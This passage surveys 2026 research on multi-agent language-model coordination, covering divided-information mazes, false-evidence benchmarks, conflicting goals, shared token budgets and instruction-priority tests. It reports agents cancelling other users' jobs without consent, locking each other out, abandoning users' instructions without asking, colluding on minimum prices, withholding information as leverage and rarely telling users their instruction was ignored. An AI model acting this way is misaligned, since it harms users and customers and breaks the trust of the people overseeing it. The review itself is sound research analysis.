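Agents in a hidden profile task get no sign that they lack a fact, but in the mazes used by Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) in *The Collaboration Gap*, they can see where information is missing. Each of two agents received a copy of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells replaced by question marks. Together, the two copies showed the whole maze. The agents could describe the maze however they liked, but they had to agree on each move.

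The experiment compared three conditions, with 100 runs of each for every model:

1. One agent has the full map.
2. One agent has both half-maps.
3. Two copies of the same model have one half-map each and talk for up to 50 turns.

Any drop in performance from the first condition to the second is due to having to merge two maps, and any further drop in the third is due to having to merge them through conversation.

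The score gives credit for partial progress. If the shortest route has a steps and the agents end b steps from the goal, they receive

(a − b) / a.

If the shortest route is 8 steps, a pair that stops 2 steps from the goal scores 0.75, and a pair that ends up 10 steps away scores −0.25. Because the conversations had no fixed format, GPT-4.1 extracted the agreed route from each transcript. A program then checked the route under many possible coordinate systems and used the most favourable one.

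Of the 32 models, about half solved nearly every maze with the full map. Roughly a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse in pairs. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88 on average and pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39, although both OpenAI models could solve mazes alone.

The agents could see which cells they were missing, so this can't be explained by a failure to suspect a gap. Many of the difficulties were about notation. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way. When o3 wrote only the opening message and GPT-4.1-mini took over, the score rose substantially, even though o3 had seen just half the map. o3's message set out a coordinate system, which suggests that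 the weaker model could do much of the remaining work once the notation was settled.

The third condition differs from the second in its rules as well as in conversation. A single agent could review its solution before submitting it and did not need a partner's consent for every step. The size of the drop therefore also depends on the rules Davidson and colleagues set for pairs.

### Separating the division of facts from the discussion

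Discussion can also help, because one agent may catch another's mistake. If a team with divided facts scores the same as a single agent with all of them, dividing the facts may have done no harm, or the benefit of discussion may have offset the harm.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separated the two effects. Their 180 tasks consist of 120 menus that two agents plan together and 60 allocations of work among three agents, each of which knows its own resources and part of the common ones. The score is the value of the plan as a percentage of the best possible value, and a plan that breaks a constraint scores zero. Besides the ordinary teams, the researchers tested a single agent that received the merged observations. For the allocation tasks they added a team in which every member had all the information. The average scores on those tasks, without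 calculation tools, were:

| Model | One agent, all facts | Team, all facts for everyone | Team, divided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

The difference between the first two columns shows the effect of discussion, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of dividing the facts. Discussion raised GPT-5.1's score by about 4 points, and dividing the facts lowered it by about 15. For GLM-4.7, discussion raised the score by 21 points and dividing the facts lowered it by 19, so the ordinary team scored about the same as the single agent. Someone who had tested only those two conditions might have concluded that dividing the facts did not lower GLM-4.7's score.

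Discussion may have helped partly because it gave the team extra attempts. A team had up to six rounds, while the single agent decided in one. A single agent might also have improved with several chances to revise its plan.

Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. On menus with numerical data, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 as a single agent and 12.1 as a team. On the allocation tasks, with a solver and a calculator, the same model scored 44.8 alone and 68.0 as a team with divided facts.

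*MASBench*, a larger benchmark from October 2026, is less able to separate these effects. Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, divide information in three ways. In 300 questions, two agents each have part of the evidence. In 200 scheduling tasks, five agents with private calendars must find a free 20-minute slot, and none may reveal its whole calendar. In 100 games on a grid, between four and eight agents collect resources and each sees only its surroundings. (A different benchmark with almost the same name, MAS-BENCH, tests distributed sorting and comes from *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026).)

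The ban on revealing a calendar is useful because it rules out giving every agent all the information, which worked very well in HiddenBench. With free conversation, teams of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus found a slot that suited everyone in 13.5% of the scheduling tasks. The success rate rose to 40% with a structured record of availability and rejected slots, and to 63.5% when the agents also had to follow fixed stages for proposing and voting.

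These results show which forms of organisation help. However, the main comparisons are between teams and don't include a single agent with all the information, so they don't show how much of the remaining failure comes from dividing it. Chu and colleagues took the questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset from 2018, so a model may have memorised some of the answers in training. Running each agent alone with its half of the evidence would show how many questions the agents can answer without a partner.

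### Absent, with a partner or false

An agent that lacks a fact may have to do quite different things to get it, depending on where the fact is:

| Where the fact is | Example from the lunch order | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| With a partner | Only the first agent knows that 8 people are vegetarian | A message between the agents |
| In the environment | No agent knows the prices, but the caterer's website lists them | A search |
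| Only with the user | Nobody has given the agents the approved budget | A question to the user |
| Replaced or contradicted by a false one | One agent's notes mention 3 vegetarians | A check against another source |

Agents often can't tell these cases apart at the start. An agent may ask its partner for a budget that neither has, or search the web for a number that the partner could have supplied. The experimenter knows where each necessary fact is and should record it, so that a question to the wrong source isn't counted as good communication. This also applies to tasks with another main purpose, such as clinic bookings in which several agents hold scattered facts about a patient, or programming tasks in which information is hidden from some agents.

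Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, compared absent and false information in 96 household tasks. The agents move through a simulated home, see it as images and have to find and place objects. Normally they start with a list of possible locations for these objects. In one condition the researchers removed the locations, and in another they added 30% false ones. Two agents had the same total number of steps as a single agent. The table gives the share of tasks solved by one agent and then by two:

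| Model | Correct list | False locations added | No locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% → 91.7% | 76.0% → 82.3% | 32.3% → 34.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.3% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 69.8% | 21.9% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4% → 88.5% | 78.1% → 81.3% | 29.2% → 29.2% |

Removing the locations did far more damage than adding false ones. The false locations were added to the true ones, so an agent that worked through the list would still reach the object after some wasted steps. The result therefore doesn't mean that false information is generally less harmful than missing information. Replacing the true locations with false ones would be a harder test and more comparable to removing them.

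Liu and colleagues conclude that a second agent helps most, in relative terms, when the information contains errors. The task counts behind the percentages make this less convincing. For GPT-5-mini, the second agent added 1 solved task with the correct list, 6 with false locations and 2 with none. In the same order, it added 16, 15 and 4 for Qwen3-32B, and 3, 3 and 0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Only GPT-5-mini shows the pattern clearly, and its result depends on a difference of five tasks.

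### A right answer from wrong information

Agents can also answer correctly as a team and still believe something false. Suppose they choose the right caterer but wrongly agree that there are 3 vegetarians. A test that scores only the choice of caterer will miss this error, which would matter to anyone using the agents' notes to order the meals.

Wan, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (October 2026). They start with a reliable description of a patient or a disaster, show part of it to all the agents and divide the rest among them. They then add plausible evidence for one wrong answer, giving some of it to one agent as its own observations and putting the rest in the text that all the agents read.

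The benchmark separately scores whether the team identifies the agent with the false evidence, how well the team's reconstructed record keeps the true facts and leaves out the false ones, and whether the team answers the question correctly. Averaged over seven models in three settings, teams scored 14.3% for identifying the agent, 43.1% for the record and 64.7% for the answer.

These percentages are not directly comparable because they have different floors and ceilings. A random guess at the unreliable agent in a team of n is correct with probability 1/n, which is 14.3% for seven agents and higher for smaller teams. Even with the complete reliable information, scores were only 87% to 89%.

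It is safer to compare each score with its own value under better conditions. On medical questions that required private evidence, GPT-4o had these results:

| Condition | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, reliable information | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Divided, reliable information | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Divided, with false information added | 28.7% | 62.7% |

Dividing reliable information among the agents lowered the record score by 30 points and the answer score by 11. An evaluation that scored only answers would therefore have missed much of the team's failure to combine that information.

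The reason seems to be that many questions don't depend on the damaged part of the record. False facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave for wrong answers, but in only 14% to 19% of their explanations for right answers. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but kept some false information, and had a model write a broader treatment plan from the team's record. In 43 cases the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. Some of these inconsistencies may have arisen because two plans can differ even when they are written from the same record. Comparing two plans written from the reliable record would show how often that happens.

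As a simple precaution, a designer of divided-information tasks can ask more than one question about each scenario, including some that depend on facts the main question doesn't use.

### CollabSim and tasks from research on human teams

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes all four of its tasks from research on human collaboration. One is a hidden profile in which three agents choose a candidate. In the Map Task (1991), a guide must describe the route on its map, in text, to a follower whose map lacks it. In Shape Factory (2004), agents trade shapes, some of which each agent can make cheaply and others only at a high cost. In DayTrader (2002), agents divide money between a private investment and a common one that pays more if others join in.

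Borrowing one of these tasks from human studies saves the experimenter from inventing a task and arguing that it tests cooperation. Each task isolates a known difficulty, and earlier studies have established which conditions are worth varying, such as message length or what partners can see of each other's work. The human results also provide a comparison, although similar scores may have different causes. A person may forget a fact during a discussion, whereas an agent usually has the full transcript in its context.

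Chen and colleagues tested four models, each with two kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt gave the agent a persona, and the other added advice from theories of collaboration. Some of the effects look dramatic. When messages in the hidden-profile task were limited to 15 words, GPT-5.5 chose the right candidate 100% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 0% with the theoretical advice. In the Map Task, its route accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the guide could see the follower's drawing. (The main text describes this view as part of the baseline, but the appendix assigns it to the separate visibility condition, which fits the results better.)

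The description of the experiments specifies the agents, rounds and time limits, but not how many sessions each figure is based on. Each figure appears to come from a single session. Three agents in one session can produce a vote accuracy of only 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, and all 16 accuracies for the hidden-profile task are among these values. In Shape Factory, the share of agents that completed their orders is always a multiple of one sixth with six agents, one eighth with eight and one tenth with ten. Averages over several sessions would almost certainly have produced some values in between.

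If each figure comes from a single session, the fall from 100% to 0% compares only two groups of three agents. The three votes within a group are also not independent, because the agents influenced each other in discussion before voting. If a team had an even chance of agreeing on the right candidate whichever prompt it received, two single sessions would give opposite results half the time.

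## Giving agents conflicting goals

The agents in the previous section's tasks lacked facts but wanted the same result. Agents that act for different people may also have different aims, and exchanging facts doesn't settle whose aim should take priority. Researchers use "conflict" for several situations that call for different behaviour.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind | Example from the lunch order | A good outcome |
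|---|---|---|
| Competition for a scarce resource | Two departments share $600 and each wants $400 | A division that gets the most out of the money |
| Incompatible assignments | One agent must book the Thai caterer and the other the Italian one, for the same lunch | The agents notice the clash and ask their users |
| Contradictory instructions to one agent | The office manager rules out meat, and a colleague asks the same agent for chicken | The agent follows the person with authority and tells the other |
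| Private against group payoff | Each agent gains by adding a dessert for its own user, but if all do so the order exceeds the limit | The agents hold back |

Scarcity often, but not always, puts private and group payoffs in conflict. A single agent that orders for both departments still has only $600 to spend, but it doesn't represent one department against the other.

### Setting the degree of conflict

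Suppose two agents must agree on one of three caterers. The first wants a low price and the second a high rating. Let a be how well an order meets the first agent's aim and b how well it meets the second's, each from 0 to 10. The cheapest caterer has a = 10 and b = 0, the best-rated one has a = 0 and b = 10, and a third caterer in between has 7 for both. The experimenter can then give each agent a payoff that counts the other's aim with a weight k:

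first agent's payoff = a + k × b

second agent's payoff = b + k × a

With k = 1, the two agents' payoffs are identical. With k = 0, each agent's payoff depends only on its own aim, and with k = −1, each agent gains what the other loses. The table lists the first agent's payoff before the second's.

| Order | k = 1 (shared) | k = 0.5 | k = 0 (separate) | k = −1 (opposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest caterer | 10, 10 | 10, 5 | 10, 0 | 10, −10 |
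| Middle caterer | 14, 14 | 10.5, 10.5 | 7, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Best-rated caterer | 10, 10 | 5, 10 | 0, 10 | −10, 10 |

At k = 0.5 the payoffs already differ, but both agents still prefer the middle caterer. They disagree only when k falls below about 0.43, because 7 + 7k is then less than 10.

The two payoffs always add up to (1 + k)(a + b), so the middle caterer is best for the pair whenever k is above −1. An experimenter can therefore increase the conflict within that range without changing the right answer. At k = −1 the payoffs add up to zero for every order, so no order is better for the pair than another and the agents can't fail to coordinate.

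The middle caterer also has to score high enough. If it scored only 4 on each aim, its total at k = 0 would be 8, below the 10 that either extreme scores. A team that chose the cheapest caterer would then get the highest possible total, even though it left the second user with nothing. A bad result counts as a coordination failure only if the scoring rule ranks another result higher, even one that doesn't satisfy everyone, and the agents could have found it with their tools and information.

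Experimenters rarely give language-model agents numerical payoffs. The agents usually infer how much each request matters from their users' messages, and the experimenter controls the conflict by making resources scarce, for example by setting a budget well below the total demand.

### 77 scenarios with shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues, whose group food orders the first section described, built the most extensive test of this kind. It has four environments.

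| Environment | What the users share | Scenarios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An overnight budget of output tokens | 25 | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible |
| Merge queue | Testing time before a software release | 3 | Value of the changes released, relative to the best plan |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 24 | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked |
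| Personal assistant | A group food order or booking | 25 | One user's particular request honoured |

All but the three merge-queue scenarios make up the benchmark MAMUBench. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **Solo:** one agent works for one user, who owns all the jobs.
- **Coordinator:** one agent receives every user's request and acts for all of them.
- **Silent team:** each user has an agent, and the agents can't send messages.
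- **Messaging team:** each user has an agent, and the agents can send messages.

Each scenario usually had 20 runs per arrangement. The personal assistant environment had 100 runs for Anthropic's Claude models and 50 for OpenAI's GPT models, while silent teams in the clinic had only 5. Only the token budget and the merge queue have a solo arrangement.

A team differs from a coordinator in its goals, in what each agent knows and in its need to send messages. The performance gap between them therefore measures the whole loss from splitting the work among agents, and goal conflict causes only part of that loss.

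### Dividing a token budget

In one API key scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs will provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor's ten are for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa writes that Friday would be fine for hers. The budget would cover, for example, all of Nadia's jobs (72 million tokens) and five of Viktor's (27 million).

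Every job starts automatically, and any agent can pause or cancel any job. If the agents treat everyone equally by leaving all jobs running at the planned rates, the budget runs out in a little over five hours, before any job has finished.

With Claude Opus 5, messaging teams reached an average of 30% of the best possible value, silent teams 7% and the coordinator 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, messaging teams reached 12%, silent teams 2% and the coordinator 32%. The coordinators' scores show that the problem is hard even for one agent with all the information.

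The agents don't see the values used for scoring, which the researchers assigned to match the priorities in the users' messages. Rescoring the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the coordinator did better. However, Sonnet 5 teams outscored the coordinator in 5 of the 25 scenarios.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers used different scenarios for each team size, so size may not explain the whole fall. In a regression over all runs, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and spending on unfinished jobs.

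Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so judging runs by group score alone would reward it. A language model judged whether the jobs' owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgements.

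The remedy that worked here was a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead raised the score, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight whose lead had to rank jobs strictly by value outscored the coordinator. This is weaker evidence for leadership than it seems, because the lead was told to spend the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Errors at the model provider also removed many runs, leaving 79 of 200 for Sonnet 5 teams of four in which only the value-ranking lead could change jobs.

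### A release with room for three changes

The merge queue poses the same problem with software changes. In its hardest scenario, four users each want a change tested and merged within 105 minutes on one testing machine, but the four changes need 130 minutes in total. The best plan merges three and drops one.

Across the three scenarios, messaging teams released an average of 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. When teams merged two changes, they merged the more valuable one first in 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

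In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without written guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. When the lead and all agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last change in its first message, teams averaged 97% with both models. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order of priority and no lead, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. The teams apparently lacked an agreed order of priority more than they lacked someone in charge, although these tests had at most five runs per scenario, and the coordinator never received the order of priority.

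### Urgent patients and a full calendar

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each handle one caller. Urgent patients need an appointment by a deadline, but the calendar is full, so an agent must move a routine patient to another time.

Each medical problem comes in two versions. In one pair, Dennis Ashfold takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that interacts with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the "assembled" version, he explains all this when he calls. In the "scattered" version, he only asks to move next week's test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions his antibiotic in passing.

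The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient a new one.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: messaging team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
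| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

With both GPT models, the gap between team and coordinator is small until the facts are scattered, when it grows to 36 and 25 points, so these teams' difficulty seems to be the scattered information. With Opus 5, the gap is about the same in both versions, at 12 and 14 points. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, so they seem to have been reluctant to put one patient's need above another's booking.

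Messages did not always help. On the runs that both completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and messaging teams in 69.5%. Silent agents could still share facts through the notes on a patient's record. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, which may have delayed bookings.

Three added instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Agents had to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, act on what another caller told them about a patient, and make the booking before ending the call. Both teams did better than their coordinators (84.3% and 74.2%), but the coordinators had not received the new instructions.

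### A request that arrives too late

The personal assistant scenarios contain a milder form of conflict. In one, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on the certified gluten-free dishes for him and saying that two cheap side dishes are enough. An order that follows the note costs $91.90, so the task has a solution.

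Darius wants less than his share, which makes the others' dinners easier to afford, so a clash of interests is unlikely to be the reason when a team ignores his note. The agents' messages suggest the problem is timing. Across the 25 scenarios, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. In the other runs where it was sent, the agent placed the order before its next turn, when the message would have appeared.

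Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team runs with various changes. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of them with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Rerunning them unchanged rescued 45.5% and 30.3%, so much of the rule's apparent benefit came from simply trying again. Letting only a lead place the order was no better than an unchanged rerun, although having a lead had helped a lot with the token budget.

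### Three assignments for one program

In all these scenarios, some joint result is better than the rest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with no such result. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The program can't end up in three languages at once, so task completion is of little use as a score. The experiment instead recorded how the agents resolved the conflict.

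With every model tested, agents soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to interfere with each other's work. Each model was run 120 times, and each run ended in one of four ways: one agent shut the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to stop or to decide in some other way, or nothing was settled. With Anthropic's Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in agreement. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting the others out or with nothing settled.

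A run's final label can leave out important behavior. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. In others, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users. An evaluation of incompatible assignments should therefore also record what happened before the agreement and whether the agents consulted a person.

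Agreement between agents can itself be harmful. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round; without one, they matched prices through the public listings. If the score were the sellers' total profit, this would look like successful cooperation, because the score would leave out the customers who pay the higher prices. An experimenter who compares private with group payoffs therefore has to decide who belongs to the group.

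### Several users and one agent

A coordinator removes the conflict between agents, but the users still want different things, and one agent now receives all their requests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, studied this situation with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They describe the agent's problem as choosing the action that maximises

w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + … + w_NU_N

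where U_i is the benefit to user i and w_i is that user's weight, among the actions that the rules allow. The benchmark fixes the weights, so each scenario has a right answer. When instructions conflict, the user with the higher authority level wins. When the agent schedules a meeting, everyone counts equally. A third task tests whether the agent gives confidential data only to authorised users.

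Nearly all of the 26 models carried out instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted than when they agreed. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, for example. For four models, Yang and colleagues also presented requests from both sets of scenarios one user at a time, which removes the conflict:

| Model | All users: requests agree | All users: requests conflict | One user alone: from the agreeing set | One user alone: from the conflicting set |
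|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 73.6% | 87.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 49.7% | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 60.2% | 66.9% | 71.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 points lower on the conflicting set than on the agreeing set with all users present, and 21 points lower with one user at a time. For this model, the requests in the conflicting set seem to have been harder even without the conflict, and the conflict explains none of the drop. Most of GPT-5.2's drop also remains when each user is alone. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, much or all of the drop disappears, which suggests that conflict did hurt them. Without the single-user runs, comparing agreeing and conflicting requests could not have distinguished these cases.

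In the meeting task, Yang and colleagues kept the participants' calendars the same but had a single organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. Because the calendars were as hard to reconcile as before, the gain must come from dealing with one person instead of several. However, a language model played the users, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. Some failures may therefore be due to the simulated users.

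### The order of contradictory instructions

An agent may also favour an instruction because of where it appears in the text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this with 1,080 scenarios containing up to five mutually exclusive instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied the instructions' source (the system's operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool or a saved note), their order, and whether they came in one message or several. A program scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, most of which ran both with and without a reasoning phase.

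When two contradictory instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's instruction at the start in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later instructions, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%, so the operator's priority seems to depend heavily on the model family.

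In tasks that involved tools or writing files, every model followed an operator's instruction over a conflicting one less often when the instruction was in the system message, where it is meant to go, than when it was labelled text in a user's message. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, so the instruction's position relative to them may be the cause.

These results matter for any comparison with a coordinator that receives several requests in one message. In the merge-queue example that Paliskara and colleagues print in full, the coordinator receives the four users' requests in the release manager's order of priority. A coordinator that worked down the list would merge the changes in the right order, while team agents, each with one request, do not receive this ordering. Shuffling the requests between runs would remove this advantage.

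Laddha and colleagues also searched for key phrases in the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, and found that at most 2.9% mentioned a conflict or hedged. A user whose instruction was not followed would usually not learn this from the agent.

### Teams that fail without a conflict

A poor score on a task with conflicting goals is weak evidence about the effect of conflict if the same agents also fail when their goals agree. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a task in which agents lose nothing by helping each other and every agent is told to maximise the group's revenue. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who holds each piece, and an agent that passes on a piece also keeps it.

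If r is the revenue from a task and n_i the number of tasks that agent i completes, the agent's own payoff and the group's are

R_i = r × n_i and W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10.

Sending a piece to another agent leaves R_i unchanged and can only raise W. The best strategy is to request everything, send whatever others request and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204.

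Over five runs per model, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that figure, the smaller o3-mini 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. In Anthropic's more recent tests on hidden profiles, where the agents also had no reason to compete, groups running most models still did far worse than single agents with all the facts. The single agents came close to 100%, while groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%.

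To find out why teams failed, Yadav and colleagues automated requesting and answering separately. When software answered every request, o3 teams reached 95% of the ceiling, so they could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, the teams reached 15%. This result and o3's recorded reasoning, which describes one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", suggest that the agents withheld information to gain leverage they had no use for.

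The same test is less convincing for o3-mini, which fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests. If the agents were only unwilling to share, they should not do worse when the software asks for them. The o3-mini agents also answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version. The automatic requests may have created a new difficulty, such as too many messages to handle in one turn.

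A small reward for sharing, worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent, almost tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the ceiling. Spelling out the best strategy raised o3's output by 83%. For GPT-5-mini, the explicit strategy helped more than the reward, raising output by 99%, while the reward raised it by 75%. In both cases the agents had the same goals from the start, but changing their incentives or instructions still made a large difference.

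## Generating tasks that can be solved and do not give away the answer

The merge queue in the previous section had only three scenarios, too few to separate a general weakness of teams from the quirks of one release plan. Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand is slow, so experimenters generate them from templates, from the rules of a simulated world, or with a language model.

| Method | What the experimenter controls | What tends to go wrong |
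|---|---|---|
| Template: fixed text with slots to fill | The wording and every value in the slots | Tasks look alike, and features that should vary separately vary together |
| Procedural world: rules and a random seed produce the map and tasks | The rules and how often each situation comes up | Nobody knows how high a score is possible |
| Language model | The topic and the type of difficulty | The text gives away the answer, contradicts itself or comes with impossible checks |

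### A thousand conversations from a template

In *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration*, Dhrif (2025) generated 1,000 conversations from templates to test a system that passes a conversation between specialised agents. Each conversation moves between five states (greeting, query, information exchange, clarification and conclusion), and a grammar of 100 rules generates the text. Dhrif could set the complexity exactly, for example from 5 to 50 entities and 1 to 8 reasoning steps. More than 20 entities trigger a hand-off to a knowledge specialist, and more than 4 reasoning steps trigger one to a reasoning specialist.

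Fixed triggers make the experiment easy to repeat, but they also make the number of hand-offs depend on how complex the conversation is. Dhrif reports that performance falls sharply beyond ten hand-offs. Conversations with that many hand-offs are probably also the most complex, so the hand-offs may not be the cause. Varying the trigger thresholds on the same conversations would separate the effect of hand-offs from that of complexity.

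The template also sets the share of clarification states in the conversations at 20%, so the amount of clarification is not evidence that an agent noticed something unclear. A quarter of the opening queries are creative tasks, which have many good answers, yet success depends on a rule-based comparison with an expected output. Dhrif accepts that the synthetic data limit realism and presents the results as evidence about idealised conditions.

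### Alem: one world at three levels of difficulty

A procedural generator can vary what the agents have to do together as well as the scenery. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents Alem, which is built on an existing survival game. Its agents explore, trade, craft tools and fight. In each episode, the generator sets which jobs need several agents, how many they need, and whether those agents must act at the same moment or one shortly after another. An agent therefore can't rely on a memorised pattern, such as a certain rock always needing two agents.

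A single number, α, sets the difficulty and is 0.3 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for hard. The map and the number of opportunities to coordinate stay the same. With a higher α, more jobs need the whole team, agents have less time for a handover, and non-specialists fail more often. A non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's job with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on easy and 10% on hard. Because α changes several things at once, one cannot tell from a drop in score which of them caused it.

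The language-model agents' scores barely changed with difficulty. Thirteen models averaged 6.1% of the maximum reward on easy, 6.1% on medium and 6.2% on hard. Agents that Tessera and colleagues had trained on the game for a billion steps fell from 21.4% to 15.3%. Raising the difficulty therefore lowers the scores of agents that are good enough at the game, but most of the language models seem to have got stuck on something that α doesn't affect. Testing only the language models might have suggested that tighter coordination makes no difference.

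The low percentages are also hard to judge without knowing what a very good team could achieve. After three billion training steps, the best trained agents collected only 18% of the maximum on the hard setting.

### Turning coordination into a problem that a solver can optimise

In some tasks, a conventional program can calculate the best possible result. *CoLLAB* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein) bases its environments on distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent controls some of the choices, each combination of choices has a numerical value, and the team tries to maximise the total.

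In a small invented version of the lunch order, the first agent chooses the caterer and the second chooses the time. Caterer A is worth 3 and caterer B 6. Noon is worth 4 and one o'clock 2. B can't deliver at noon, so that combination carries a penalty of 10.

| Choice | Caterer | Time | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at noon | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| A at one | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B at noon | 6 | 4 | −10 | 0 |
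| B at one | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If each agent picks its own favourite, they end up with B at noon and a total of 0. The best total is 8, so a team that agrees on A at noon gets 88% of the maximum. Ten agents with five options each have about 9.8 million combinations, and a solver can often find the best one without trying them all.

CoLLAB gives language-model agents such a problem as natural-language instructions, lets them talk, and compares their result with that of established solvers. Mahmud and colleagues built three environments, and they can enlarge the problem by adding agents or making the decisions more complex, or change how they present it. UMass AISec's *Terrarium Framework Documentation* lists a power grid, meeting scheduling and a personal assistant as domains that take their scoring values from CoLLAB.

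A solver gives the true maximum score only if it is exact. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Terrarium* that some classical methods give up the guarantee of an optimum to save time or memory. The text given to the agents must also contain enough information to identify the best choice. If one user writes "I'd prefer B" and the other writes "noon suits us best", these messages don't show that B at one o'clock is worth more than A at noon, so a team that chooses A loses a point because of the wording.

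Models can satisfy a task's constraints much more often than they find the best answer. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tested single models on 200 optimisation tasks with solver-verified answers. The best model satisfied all the constraints on 65.0% of tasks, but no model gave an answer that was both valid and optimal on more than 30.5%. Checking only whether answers met the constraints would have missed this difference.

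### Planting a solution first

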